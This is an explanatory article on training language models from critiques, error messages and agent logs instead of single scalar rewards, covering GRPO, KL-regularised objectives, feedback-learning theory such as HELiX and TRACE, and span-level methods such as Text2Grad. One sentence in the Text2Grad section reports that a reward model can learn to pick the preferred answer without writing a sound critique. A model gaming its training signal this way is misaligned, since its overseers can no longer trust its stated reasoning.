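# Learning from critiques, execution traces and logs instead of a single reward

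## What a reward tells a learner and what it leaves out

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, an evaluator returns a number for how well it did, and an algorithm adjusts the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The method is decades old, and since the early 2020s it has become a standard stage in building language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. On many current training tasks, evaluation also produces more detailed information, such as error messages, written critiques and logs of every command the system ran. Standard algorithms discard this information, but a group of newer ones, mostly from 2025 and 2026, try to learn from it.

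In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) trained language models on programming-contest problems. One error message from their test environment reads "ZeroDivisionError: division by zero" and gives the line of the submitted solution, 73, and the input on which the program crashed, two short lists of numbers. A programmer who read it would know that the code ran as far as line 73, that a denominator there became zero, and which input to try again after the repair. A learner in the standard set-up receives only a reward of 0, which it would also get for a program that was too slow, a program that failed one test out of fifty, or a page of nonsense.

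The single number is a *scalar reward*. Anything that carries more than a score is *rich feedback*.

### How a score changes a model

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. The model's *policy* is this rule for choosing the next token, given the question and the text so far. A *rollout* is one complete attempt, from the first token to the last. Training changes the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine the probabilities.

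In *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of his online textbook, Lambert writes the parameter update for the algorithms discussed here as the direction in parameter space that makes a token more likely, multiplied by a number for how good the outcome was. A positive number raises the token's probability and a negative one lowers it. When this number is measured relative to some average, it is called the *advantage*.

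The score can come from human judgments or from a program. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers to the same question, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people prefer. The reward model then scores the policy's answers, and the algorithm uses those scores to update the policy. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with an automatic check, such as whether the final answer to a math problem is right or whether a program passes its tests. This reward is often just 1 or 0.

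A reward means little without a point of comparison, since 0.6 may be excellent on one question and poor on another. The older algorithm PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) gets its comparison from a value model, a further network about as large as the policy, which predicts the reward to expect at each token. That is expensive, and it is hard to make accurate when only the last token of an answer receives a score. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which describes the training of a 7-billion-parameter model for mathematics, introduced a cheaper alternative, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The algorithm samples a group of G answers to one question and compares each answer's reward with the group's average:

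A_i = r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)

Here r_i is the reward of answer i, and A_i is the advantage of every token in that answer. The original version also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Hübotter and colleagues follow later work and omit this division, and the simpler form is enough for this explanation.

Suppose the model makes eight attempts at the contest problem and two pass. The average reward is 0.25, so each token in the two passing programs has an advantage of 0.75 and each token in the six failing ones has −0.25. If one of the six is the program that crashed on line 73, its first 72 lines may be good, yet training lowers the probability of every token in them with the same weight as the faulty division. Working out which parts of an attempt caused its failure is called *credit assignment*. GRPO handles it by averaging over many attempts. Good lines also appear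 in successful programs, so the errors tend to cancel. This works in practice. Trained with 64 sampled answers per question, the DeepSeekMath model reached 51.7% on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, which beat every open model of up to 70 billion parameters at the time.

If all eight attempts fail, the average reward is 0 and every advantage is 0 − 0 = 0. The rewards then don't change the model, even though the test environment may have returned eight different error messages. Eight successes also leave the model unchanged, but less is lost. On hard problems, groups with no successes are normal. If a model solves a problem once in a hundred attempts, a group of eight contains no success about 92% of the time, and a group of 64 contains none about 53% of the time. Hübotter and colleagues singled out contest problems on which even 64 attempts yield a success less than 3% of the time,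 so a model learning from pass or fail alone gets almost no signal from them.

One remedy is to score each step instead of the whole answer. *DeepSeekMath* tried this too, with a model that rates every step of a solution. Stanford AI Lab's *RL Throws Away Almost Everything Evaluators Have to Say* argues that a number at every step still does not explain what went wrong or how to fix it. That seems right, but it understates the value of step scores, because a low score at line 73 would at least locate the fault. The score would not show that the fault is a division by zero, or that only certain inputs trigger it.

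An old argument for why a scalar should suffice is the computer scientist Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis*, which holds that all goals amount to maximising the expected sum of a numerical signal. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) points out that the hypothesis dates from a time when algorithms could only operate on numbers. Even if the hypothesis is true, it concerns what a goal is and doesn't imply that a learner should learn from the reward alone. A learner whose goal is exactly to pass the tests may still reach it sooner by reading the error message, and theorists can prove this under some assumptions.

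### Staying close to a reference model

A model that trains on rewards alone can drift towards strange text that happens to score well. Developers therefore tether it to a *reference model*, usually a frozen copy of the policy from before the reinforcement learning. For this they need a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The usual choice is the *KL divergence* (after the statisticians Kullback and Leibler):

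KL(p ‖ q) = Σ_i p(i) · log( p(i) / q(i) )

The KL divergence of p from q is the average, weighted by p, of the logarithm of p_i/q_i, where p_i and q_i are the two probabilities of outcome i. If p gives two tokens the probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 while q gives them 0.5 each, the result is about 0.37 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. Swapping p and q gives 0.51, so the order matters and KL is not a distance in the everyday sense. It is never negative, is zero only when the two distributions are equal, and is infinite if an outcome has zero probability under q but not under p.

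With this measure, the goal of training is to find the policy π that maximises

J(π) = E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref )

where x is the question, y is a complete answer that π writes, E is the average over such answers, and π_ref is the reference model. The first term is the expected reward. The second is a charge for moving away from the reference model, and β sets the price. (In *DeepSeekMath* the coefficient was 0.04, with rewards that the algorithm had first normalised.) This objective has an exact solution:

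π_opt(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

The optimal policy π_opt multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's reward, then divides by Z(x), the sum of these products over all possible answers, so that the probabilities add up to one. To see why this policy is the best, we can rewrite the objective as J(π) = β · log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π_opt). The first term does not depend on π. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when π equals π_opt, so the objective is highest there.

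Suppose the reference model answers a question correctly 10% of the time, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. With β = 0.5, the probability of each correct answer is multiplied by exp(2), about 7.4, and after rescaling, the correct answers have a total probability of 45%. This total rises to 94% at β = 0.2, but is only 12% at β = 5, which penalizes departures from the reference model heavily. The formula has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior belief and the exponential of the reward as the evidence.

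The formula also shows that a pass-or-fail reward doesn't distinguish between wrong answers. Every wrong answer has a reward of 0 and so a factor of exp(0) = 1, which leaves the ratio between the probabilities of any two wrong answers the same as in the reference model. The program that needs one check for a zero denominator becomes no more likely relative to the page of nonsense. This is true at the optimum, with unlimited data and perfect training. In practice, nobody can sum over all possible answers to compute Z(x). Algorithms such as GRPO move towards the optimum by sampling, so they again face the problem of groups in which every attempt fails.

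A message such as "division by zero, line 73" can't be used as r in either formula, because r has to be a number. A method that learns from the message must either convert it into numbers or use it in some other way. For example, *self-distillation* shows the message to the model, then trains the model to match the predictions it made after seeing the message.

### Kinds of rich feedback

An evaluator usually has detailed information about an attempt before reducing it to a score. A Stanford AI Lab post gives the example of a judge who likes a cake's ganache and wants far more cherries, but writes down only "4/5". The baker learns that this cake was better than one rated 3, but not that it needs more cherries. In another example from the post, a program gives two candidate drug molecules scores of 5.037 and 4.236. A breakdown of their properties shows that the higher-scoring molecule is more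 drug-like but binds the target protein more weakly, probably because it lacks a basic amine, a chemical group that the other molecule has. A chemist with the breakdown would try adding an amine to the higher-scoring molecule, but couldn't get that idea from the scores alone.

Sources of rich feedback differ in what they add to a score and in whether a system can still use them after it is trained and deployed.

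| Kind of feedback | What it adds to a score | In training or in use |
|---|---|---|
| Critique by a person | Which parts worked, which did not, what the person wanted instead | Mainly training; in use only where someone reviews the work |
| Critique by a model | Reasons for the judgement and suggested repairs, as reliable as the critic | Both |
| Compiler and test output | Type and place of the error, the failing input, expected and actual results | Training; in use wherever the code can run and tests exist |
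| Tool output | The content of a search result, a service's reply, the reason for a rejected request | Both |
| Agent log | The order of steps, and so the point where a run went off course | Both, though the complete log exists only after the run |
| User's follow-up message | What the user meant, what is missing or unwelcome | Arises in use; developers can train on it later |

The same text can be used both while a model works on a task and later to train it. Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, describe a coding agent, a language model that uses tools over many steps, as it tries to fix a reported bug. The agent writes a patch, runs the tests, reads the error messages and revises. Its parameters don't change, so unless it keeps notes, it carries nothing it learned over to the next bug. Later, its developers collect the successful and failed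 runs and train the model on them, which changes it lastingly. *More Than a Score* (2026), a paper on recommendation systems, similarly divides earlier work into systems that revise an answer or keep written reflections for the next attempt and systems that change the parameters.

Feedback given while a model is in use can help a good deal without any training. In *Chain-of-Experience for Continual LLM Improvement*, Tu, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave eight 2025-generation models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, up to twenty rounds at each problem, with all their earlier attempts in view. On two coding benchmarks, the models averaged 66.4% when they saw only their own attempts, 73.4% when they also saw a model's critique, and 75.0% when they saw results from the public tests. All three figures are inflated because they count the best round.

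Outside coding, however, Tu and colleagues found that a written critique helped less than a bare signal of right or wrong. The models scored 62.5% without feedback, 67.1% with a model's critique and 75.1% with the right-or-wrong signal. That signal came from the answer key, while the critique came from a model that could be mistaken about the same things as the writer. Detailed feedback is therefore of little use unless it is accurate. Tu and colleagues treat the answer key as an upper bound because real settings often have none. Tayal and colleagues report that self-critique has the same weakness, which gets worse when the critic shares the writer's blind spots.

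Test output and tool output avoid that circle, since a reported crash on line 73 really happened. But a model can still misread the cause. The zero in the denominator may come from a wrong assumption on line 20, in which case patching only line 73 fixes just the symptom. Access to tests can also be limited. Hübotter and colleagues follow the custom of programming contests, where the learner gets feedback from public tests while private tests decide the final result, and a user who asks for a short script may have no tests at all. *RLxF*, a 2026 workshop at ICML, a large machine-learning conference, extends the category to what it calls world feedback, such as delays, energy use, safety metrics and market responses. This feedback is often numerical too, but it consists of many noisy measurements over time, and they arrive late.

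Logs hold the most information but are used the least. According to Stanford AI Lab, a research agent may run for 5 to 30 minutes on one task and record its tool calls, intermediate reasoning and errors, but training then reduces this record to one reward. Many reward models also write a critique before they give a score, and *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* notes that training typically keeps the score and discards the reasoning. The paper also argues that mixed feedback is far more common than pure praise or pure complaint. For example, a user who replies that a summary is accurate but too long for an email approves of its accuracy and corrects its length, and a single number can't separate the two.

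A model that receives a message may still fail to use it. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) tested six small language models on tool use and compared how likely each was to write a particular faulty call before and after the transcript recorded that call and its error message. All six became more likely to repeat the call, by 17.38 nats on average, which multiplies a probability that began near zero by tens of millions. Most of the increase came from the models' tendency to copy the call once it was in the transcript. The error message itself also raised the probability slightly on these tasks, plausibly because explaining the fault requires naming the tool and the offending argument again. The paper adds that such models can sometimes read error messages, but on its code-repair tasks the effect of the copied text was typically about 61 times as large as that of the message.

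## When richer feedback provably speeds up learning

Debates about scalar rewards often confuse whether a single number can express everything people might want from a system with how quickly the system can learn from that number. The lock on a safe, for example, defines success perfectly, since the door either opens or stays shut, but a burglar with no other clue has to try the combinations one by one.

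### Whether one number can express a goal

Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is enough*, proposed that intelligence and related abilities, such as knowledge, learning and perception, all serve to maximise reward. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), a reply by Vamplew and colleagues, first establishes that "reward" in this proposal means a single number. Silver and colleagues wrote that one number can represent weighted combinations of objectives, trade-offs over time and different attitudes to risk, and they regarded methods with several rewards as solutions to special cases. Vamplew and colleagues prefer a separate reward for each objective. One reason to agree is that a weighted sum fixes the trade-off between, say, speed and safety before learning begins, so anyone who later wants a different balance has to retrain the system.

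A Markov reward depends only on the current situation and the action taken, not on what happened earlier. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), by Abel and colleagues, proves that there are tasks that no Markov reward can express. It also gives efficient algorithms that decide whether a Markov reward can express a given task and, if so, construct one.

Some tasks can't be specified by giving each choice its own reward. Suppose a driver passes two crossings and may keep left or right, as long as they keep to the same side at both. Write LR for left at the first crossing and right at the second, and so on. If each choice at each crossing has its own reward, the totals for LL and RR add up to the same sum as the totals for LR and RL, because both pairs contain the same four rewards. So if LL and RR both have the highest possible total, LR and RL must have it too, and the reward can't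 rule them out.

*On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that a reward made of several numbers can always pick out a given set of deterministic policies, meaning policies that don't choose actions at random. Two numbers are enough for the driver. One is +1 for left at the first crossing and −1 for left at the second, and the other is its negative. A policy passes if both totals are at least zero. LL and RR pass, while LR and RL each have one total below zero.

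A single number also works if it can depend on both choices together. In language model training it usually can, because the checker has the complete answer and can give 1 to any set of answers and 0 to the rest. The limits Abel and colleagues found therefore matter less here than for a robot rewarded at every step. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) sets out the conditions under which Sutton's reward hypothesis holds. All these results concern what a reward can express, and Abel and colleagues left the reward's effect on learning to later work.

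### Counting guesses and bits

Suppose a learner has to find a hidden number from 1 to 1,000, with every number equally likely. If the learner finds out only whether each guess is right, it can do no better than try the numbers one by one, which takes about 500 guesses on average. If it also finds out whether the hidden number is higher or lower than a wrong guess, it can start at 500 and keep guessing the middle of the remaining range. This takes about nine guesses on average and never more than ten, since 2^10 is 1,024.

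Information theory explains the difference. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. To pick out one of 1,000 numbers takes log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, its result carries on average

H(p) = −p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p)

bits. This is a full bit at p = 0.5 but only 0.08 bits at p = 0.01. The first guess among 1,000 numbers earns 0.011 bits, because the learner expected a no anyway. "Higher" or "lower" after a guess in the middle carries about one bit every time. In general, if N answers are equally likely and no attempt yields more than b bits about which one is right, the learner needs at least about log₂(N)/b attempts.

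Yes-or-no feedback can be enough to learn quickly if the learner can choose what to ask. Someone looking for a number between 1 and 1,000 can find it in ten questions by starting with "is it above 500?" and halving the range each time. With a pass-or-fail reward, the learner can only ask whether a particular attempt is right, and on a hard problem the answer is nearly always no.

Researchers often apply this arithmetic to language models. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* describes a binary reward as "a single bit of information per rollout". The *TRL documentation*, the manual for a Hugging Face training library, gives roughly the same figure to explain why reinforcement learning can work with few trainable parameters. A pass-or-fail reward carries at most one bit, so 10,000 problems with 32 attempts at each yield at most 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes.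 A blog post, *Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL*, reports 60 training runs in which a learner had to memorise a random number from 1 to N. The results fit the theory, which predicts that the effort doesn't grow with N if the learner sees the number itself, but grows in proportion to N if it sees only whether its guess was right.

Reinforcement learning works even though it provides only one number for a rollout that may run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, whereas pretraining provides an error signal at every token (*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency*, 2026). This is probably partly because a few bits can matter a great deal. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) proves that picking one of N fixed candidates conveys at most log₂ N bits about the checker, or three bits for a choice among eight training runs, and adds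 that so little information can still go with a large difference in score. A pretrained model also already gives sensible answers a fair probability, so the reward only has to favour the right ones among them.

Bit counts can also overstate how useful feedback is. A 200-word critique carries roughly 1,000 bits by Claude Shannon's estimate of about one bit per letter of English, but if it discusses only layout, none of those bits help to find a wrong formula. Only information about the right answer counts, and *Verification with Transfer* (2026) notes that a learner may not be able to use the information it receives. For example, the product of two large primes determines both primes, but it doesn't help a learner that can't factor it. Tayal and colleagues suggest that rate-distortion theory, the mathematics of lossy compression, may show how much of a critique's information remains when the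 critique is reduced to a score.

### A model of learning from language

Tayal and colleagues also wrote in September 2026 that learning from verbal feedback lacks formal guarantees. That is fair for most methods in use, but a guarantee exists for an idealised learner. The setting for this guarantee comes from *LLF-Bench* (2023), a benchmark by Cheng and colleagues that replaces numerical rewards with text and lets researchers choose whether the text contains suggestions, explanations or a judgement of performance. Xu, Nie and colleagues (2025) modelled this setting mathematically in *Provably Learning from Language Feedback*.

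At each step t, the learner picks an action A_t from a finite set and receives feedback O_t, a text drawn at random from a distribution f*(A_t) that depends on the action. The action also has a reward r*(A_t) between 0 and 1, which the learner never sees. The reward serves only to measure the learner's *regret*, the total it lost over T steps by not choosing the best action every time:

Regret(T) = Σ_t ( max_a r*(a) − E[ r*(A_t) ] )

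A *hypothesis* η (eta) is a text that describes the situation fully enough to determine the reward and the feedback for every action. In the guessing game, one hypothesis is "the number is 637". For a film recommender, a hypothesis could describe the user's taste. H is the set of all hypotheses, and one of them, η*, is true. The learner can work out the reward r_η(a) that hypothesis η implies for action a, but it needn't be able to predict the wording of the feedback. It has a *verifier*, a function ℓ(a, o, η) that is 0 if feedback o on action a fits hypothesis η, and a penalty of up to 1 if it doesn't. After a guess of 500 and the reply "higher", the verifier returns 0 for the hypothesis 637 and 1 for the hypothesis 212. If the feedback is a critique of a summary, a language model could act as the verifier by judging whether the critique is consistent with a given set of marking criteria.

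Nothing so far ties the feedback to the reward. Xu and colleagues call feedback *reward-informative* if there is a constant C > 0 such that, for every action a and every rival hypothesis η′,

( r_η(a) − r_η′(a) )² ≤ C · E[ ℓ(a, O, η′) − ℓ_min(a) ]

Here O is feedback generated under η, and ℓ_min(a) is the lowest expected penalty that any hypothesis gets on such feedback. The condition requires feedback on an action to separate any two hypotheses that disagree about how good the action is, and to separate them more clearly when they disagree more. "Higher" and "lower" meet the condition, since the reply to a guess also reveals whether the guess was right. Remarks about layout don't meet it, but a plain reward does, so ordinary reinforcement learning is a special case of the model.

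Xu and colleagues measure how hard a problem is by adapting the *eluder dimension*, which Russo and Van Roy introduced in 2013. This is roughly the length of the longest series of actions in which each action's result can still surprise a learner that knows the results of all the earlier ones. In the adapted version, the *transfer eluder dimension*, the learner predicts rewards from earlier feedback instead of earlier rewards.

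Formally, an action a is ε-transfer dependent on earlier actions a_1, …, a_n if every pair of hypotheses η, η′ that satisfies

Σ_i ( E[ ℓ(a_i, O_i, η) ] − ℓ_min(a_i) ) ≤ ε²

also satisfies |r_η(a) − r_η′(a)| ≤ ε, where the feedback O_i and the minimum ℓ_min now come from η′. So if the feedback so far can't separate two hypotheses, they must agree about the reward of a to within ε. The dimension dim_TE(H, ℓ, ε) is the length of the longest sequence in which, for some ε′ ≥ ε, no action is ε′-transfer dependent on the ones before it.

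Xu and colleagues prove that for reward-informative feedback the transfer eluder dimension is never larger than the ordinary eluder dimension, once the verifier's penalty includes the factor C. By this measure, adding words to a reward can't make a problem harder, as one would expect for an ideal learner, which could always ignore the words. The small models in *Feedback That Backfires* fell short of this ideal and copied the faulty calls in their own transcripts.

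### Exponential gains

In the paper's simplest example of a large gain, the learner must guess a hidden string of L binary digits, with a reward of 1 for the exact string and 0 for anything else. From the reward alone, the learner may have to try all 2^L strings, which is over a million for L = 20. If the feedback marks each digit as right or wrong, the learner can find the string after one attempt by flipping the wrong digits. The transfer eluder dimension is 1 for any L.

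An argument with L steps is closer to what language models produce. Suppose each step has S candidates and the reward is 1 only if every step is right. The table gives the dimensions Xu and colleagues derived for four kinds of feedback, and the values these formulas give when S = 10 and L = 5.

| Feedback on an attempt | Transfer eluder dimension, up to a constant | S = 10, L = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Whether all steps are right | S^L | 100,000 |
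| Position of the first wrong step | S · L | 50 |
| Position of the first wrong step and its correction | L | 5 |
| The full solution | 1 | 1 |

Knowing the position of the first mistake saves the most tries, because it splits one huge search into five small ones. The learner tries candidates for step 1 until the reported mistake moves to a later step, then does the same there, so the numbers of tries for each step are added instead of multiplied. An error message that names line 73 helps in the same way, as long as the fault is on that line. This exponential gain doesn't depend on language, since scores for every step would also provide it, and only the correction needs more than a score.

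The example also understates how well reward-only learning works for a pretrained model, because it assumes a learner with no idea which candidates are good. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes five steps without a mistake in 33% of its attempts, which is often enough for pass-or-fail rewards to work well. Over twenty such steps it succeeds about 1% of the time, and this exponential decline in successes starts to slow learning.

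### The algorithm and its guarantee

Xu and colleagues' algorithm, HELiX, learns by eliminating hypotheses. Each round has three steps:

1. Discard every hypothesis whose average penalty from the verifier is clearly above the lowest one. Discarded hypotheses never return.
2. If some action is best under all the surviving hypotheses, take it.
3. Otherwise, find the surviving hypothesis that promises the highest reward and take the action that is best if it is true.

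Step 3 is optimism, a standard principle of exploration: either the action turns out well, or the feedback on it should count against the hypothesis. Step 2 prevents needless exploration when the feedback has revealed the best action but not how good the others are. The regret then satisfies

Regret(T) ≤ Õ( T^(3/4) · (log N)^(1/4) · √dim_TE )

where N is the number of hypotheses that the verifier can meaningfully tell apart (a covering number) and Õ hides constants and logarithmic factors. Total regret grows more slowly than T, so the average regret per step shrinks towards zero. To halve that average, the bound requires sixteen times as many steps. For learning directly from rewards, the usual bound grows as √T, and four times as many steps are enough. Xu and colleagues attribute the slower rate to how little they assume about the verifier, and they recover √T when its penalty is a squared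 error. Any gain from richer feedback therefore has to come from a smaller dimension.

A small transfer eluder dimension guarantees fast learning but isn't necessary for it, as the guessing game shows. The dimension is 999 whether the replies are yes-or-no or "higher" and "lower". It is based on the longest possible series of surprises, and a learner that guesses 1, 2, 3 and so on may get "higher" every time without learning whether the next number is right. The bound therefore doesn't reflect the improvement from about 500 guesses to 10. HELiX might not achieve this improvement either, since every remaining number has the same highest possible reward and no rule favours the middle. If it chose at random among the remaining numbers, it would need about 12 guesses on average.

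Demonstrations and comparisons between two answers aren't always reward-informative. A demonstration generally doesn't show how good the alternatives are, although in the example with reasoning steps, the full solution fixes every reward because all other answers earn 0. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) studied both as ways of conveying a reward function. With unlimited data, comparisons narrowed down the reward function most, while demonstrations conveyed more per query when queries were limited. Even unlimited feedback from a single environment left some ambiguity about the reward.

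Theorists studied learning from indirect signals long before language models. In *partial monitoring*, the learner receives a signal that may differ from its reward, and it knows in advance which signals each action can produce and under what circumstances. Bartók and colleagues showed in 2014 that such games with finitely many actions and outcomes fall into four classes, in which the lowest achievable regret is zero or grows roughly as √T, T^(2/3) or T. It grows as T^(2/3) when the learner must sometimes take actions it knows to be poor to get information, and as T when the learner can't learn. The theory also gives lower bounds on regret, which the transfer eluder dimension doesn't. But it needs the complete table of signals, and nobody can list in advance the critique that every possible answer would receive. Xu and colleagues use the verifier in place of that table.

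### When the learner misreads the feedback

The guarantee for HELiX requires *unbiased* feedback, meaning that for every action, the true hypothesis must have the lowest expected penalty. This allows for occasional misreadings, which average out, but not systematic ones. If the hidden number is 637 and the learner misreads the reply to a guess of 500 as "lower", it discards every number above 500, and no later reply brings them back. Xu and colleagues also analyze a verifier that is only approximately right. If the true hypothesis's expected penalty can exceed the lowest one by Δ, the bound gains a term of order √Δ for every step. For Δ = 0.01, that is on the order of 0.1 per step, and more data doesn't remove it.

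In a practical version, Xu and colleagues prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet to propose several hypotheses, suggest an action for each, and score every action under every hypothesis. This did better than ordinary step-by-step prompting on the games Battleship and Minesweeper, but used about four times as many tokens. In ten Battleship games checked by hand, the proposed hypotheses included the true one at 96% of steps. That is encouraging, but Battleship's feedback on hits and misses is mechanical and truthful, which no human or model critic can match. The ordinary prompting also had access to the game's feedback, so the experiment tests an exploration strategy and doesn't show that text feedback works better than a reward.

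Li, Jiang and Li (2026) come closer to that comparison in *Constraint Tree Exploration for Learning from Language Feedback*. They ran three prompting methods with a small language model, Qwen3-4B, on film recommendation and two guessing games. Each method received the feedback as the original text, as a yes-or-no signal, or as the exact requirement the attempt had violated. The exact requirement gave the best result in all nine combinations of method and task, and the original text did worse than the yes-or-no signal in seven. One method succeeded on 26% of the film tasks with the text, 35% with the yes-or-no signal and 42% with the exact requirement. Both shorter forms came from the text, so the small model evidently failed to extract what it needed.

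Li and colleagues designed an algorithm, TRACE, for a learner that may misread feedback. It assumes that a user has K hidden requirements among M candidates. When feedback seems to identify a requirement, TRACE makes several attempts that satisfy it and adopts the requirement only if no reply contradicts it. The bound on the number of tests grows with M if the learner has to propose candidates blindly, but with K/p if feedback can identify requirements, where p is the chance that an informative reply reveals a missing one. In the code-breaking game Mastermind, as M rose from 9 to 60, the average number of candidates tested rose from 9 to 51 with blind proposals and from 4 to 18 when feedback could identify requirements.

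The K/p bound assumes that every requirement the learner extracts is true. Li and colleagues also ran tests without that assumption, replacing extracted requirements with false ones half the time. TRACE still succeeded on 60% of the film tasks, compared with 8% for the best method that adopted requirements immediately. This protection depends on recognising contradictions correctly. With blind proposals, 57% of runs produced at least one acceptable recommendation when fixed rules were used to detect contradictions, but only 21% did when a language model was used instead.

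## Turning critiques and logs into rewards for parts of an answer

In Xu and colleagues' example of an argument with several steps, most of the saving came from knowing where the first mistake was. A number can convey that if it is attached to the right place in the answer. This suggests that one cautious way to use rich feedback is to keep reinforcement learning, with its rewards and advantages, and use the text only to decide which parts of an answer to reward or penalize. A *span* is an unbroken stretch of an answer, such as a phrase or a line of code, and a *span-level reward* is a number that applies to one span instead of the whole answer. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment, points out that older reinforcement learning had no counterpart to a language model that can read and comment on half-finished work.

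### How Text2Grad works

One such method, *Text2Grad* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), collects critiques, trains a reward model on them, and then trains the policy.

To collect critiques, the researchers gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, a question and an answer, along with the test results and error output if the answer was code. GPT-4o reasoned about the answer's quality, wrote a one-paragraph critique and then quoted the phrases that helped or harmed the answer most (for summaries, at most two of each). The critique has to support the quotes, and the quotes have to be exact so that a program can find them in the answer by text search. Each token t gets the reward δ_t = +1 if it is in a good phrase, −1 if it is in a poor phrase and 0 otherwise. On summaries, about 30% of tokens got a nonzero reward.

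The policy writes new answers throughout training, and all of them need labels. So Wang and colleagues trained a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to imitate GPT-4o. It writes a critique and then lists the good and poor phrases. This model serves as the reward model but never gives an overall score. The GPT-4o annotations for all three tasks in the paper cost about $73.

A critique written before a verdict doesn't always support it. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* shows that when developers reward a model only for picking the better of two answers, it can learn to guess correctly without writing a sound critique. The paper's remedy is to also compare the model's critiques with human ones. Text2Grad's reward model learns to imitate whole critiques, which should reduce this problem.

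To train the policy, Text2Grad uses PPO with its standard formula for advantages:

e_t = δ_t + k_t + γ · V_(t+1) − V_t

A_t = e_t + (γλ) · e_(t+1) + (γλ)² · e_(t+2) + …

Here k_t is the penalty for moving away from the reference model, V_t is the value model's prediction of the reward still to come at token t, and γ and λ are numbers between 0 and 1 that give less weight to later rewards. The term e_t measures how much better token t turned out than the value model predicted. Ordinary PPO uses the same formula, but with δ_t equal to zero at every token except the last.

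Suppose an answer has 100 tokens and only token 50 has a label, −1. If γλ = 0.95 and we ignore k and V, token 50 has an advantage of −1, token 30 has −0.36, and the tokens after the 50th have 0. If the −1 came at the end as a score for the whole answer, the last token would have −1 and token 50 only −0.08. A span-level penalty therefore doesn't affect the text after the fault, but it partly penalizes the text before it, which is reasonable, since an earlier phrase may have led to the poor one. Wang and colleagues calculate that a reward 20 tokens before the end counts about 2.8 times as much as the same reward at the end, and conclude that credit assignment for early tokens is almost three times as effective. But 2.8 is 1/0.95^20, so this gain disappears if γλ = 1, whereas the tokens after the fault have an advantage of 0 whatever the value of γλ.

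### Results on summaries, code and questions

The table compares Text2Grad with PPO trained on a single score per answer. All the models have 8 billion parameters. In the version without reasoning, GPT-4o marked phrases without first writing an explanation.

| Test | Before reinforcement learning | PPO, one score | Text2Grad without reasoning | Text2Grad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of Reddit posts (ROUGE-L) | 0.195 | 0.262 | 0.275 | 0.291 |
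| Code, average of four test sets | 61.1% | 62.5% | 59.2% | 66.1% |
| Open questions (AlpacaEval 2.0) | 22.6 | 32.4 | 28.6 | 34.7 |
| Science questions (ARC-Challenge) | 80.5 | 82.7 | 83.1 | 84.4 |
| Conversations (MT-Bench, out of 10) | 6.87 | 7.43 | 7.49 | 7.58 |

The gains over PPO are modest but appear on every test, and they also appeared with another model, Mistral-7B. Each training step took 9–11% longer. ROUGE-L measures how closely a summary's wording follows one written by a person. GPT-4o scored only 0.203 on it, so a high score probably reflects the dataset's style more than quality. But GPT-4 also judged Text2Grad's summaries better than PPO's.

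Without the reasoning, Text2Grad made the model worse at code than it had been before reinforcement learning. The policy update never uses the words of the critique, so writing them can only help by improving the labels. Other changes to the labels also lowered ROUGE-L on summaries. It fell to 0.196 when about 70% of the tokens had labels, to 0.237 when nouns and verbs counted more than other words, and to 0.253 when the start of each phrase counted most. All three scores are below PPO's 0.262, so badly placed local rewards can be worse than one global reward. With feedback from people instead of GPT-4o, ROUGE-L was 0.286, almost as good as the full method.

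These experiments don't fully separate the benefit of local rewards from the benefit of a good teacher. Text2Grad's reward model learned from GPT-4o's judgements, while PPO's learned from pairs of better and worse answers. But when PPO used GPT-4o's right-or-wrong labels for individual sentences or blocks of code, it scored 0.254 on summaries and 60.3% on code, worse than PPO with one score. More importantly, PPO's score for code came from a learned reward model, although tests were available, so the results don't show that Text2Grad would beat RLVR, which uses the test results directly.

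### Finding the fault by running the program

A comparison with RLVR comes from Kumar, Kumar and Gupta (2026), in *Execution-Grounded Credit Assignment for GRPO in Code Generation*. Their method starts from the usual GRPO advantage A and decides where in the program to apply it. If the program crashes, it goes to the place named in the error message, such as the division on line 73. If the program runs but fails a test, the method runs a known correct solution on the same input, records the values of the variables in both programs, and looks for the earliest point where they differ. A second language model, the debugger, helps to line up the two records. Each token in the faulty span S then gets

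a_t = A / |S|

where |S| is the number of tokens in S, and all other tokens get 0. In a program of 400 tokens with a faulty span of 10, each faulty token gets 40 times the weight it would have if the method spread A evenly. The method does spread A evenly over programs that pass, and over programs too different from the correct solution to compare.

A 6.7-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO scored 79.0% on HumanEval and 67.4% on MBPP, two sets of short programming problems. With the new method, it scored 82.1% and 68.9%. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so the gain there is about five problems. Most of that gain disappeared when the method penalised random spans or points later than the first difference, which is good evidence that the location matters. Using a language model's critique as the reward gave 76.3% on HumanEval, below the model's 78.6% before training.

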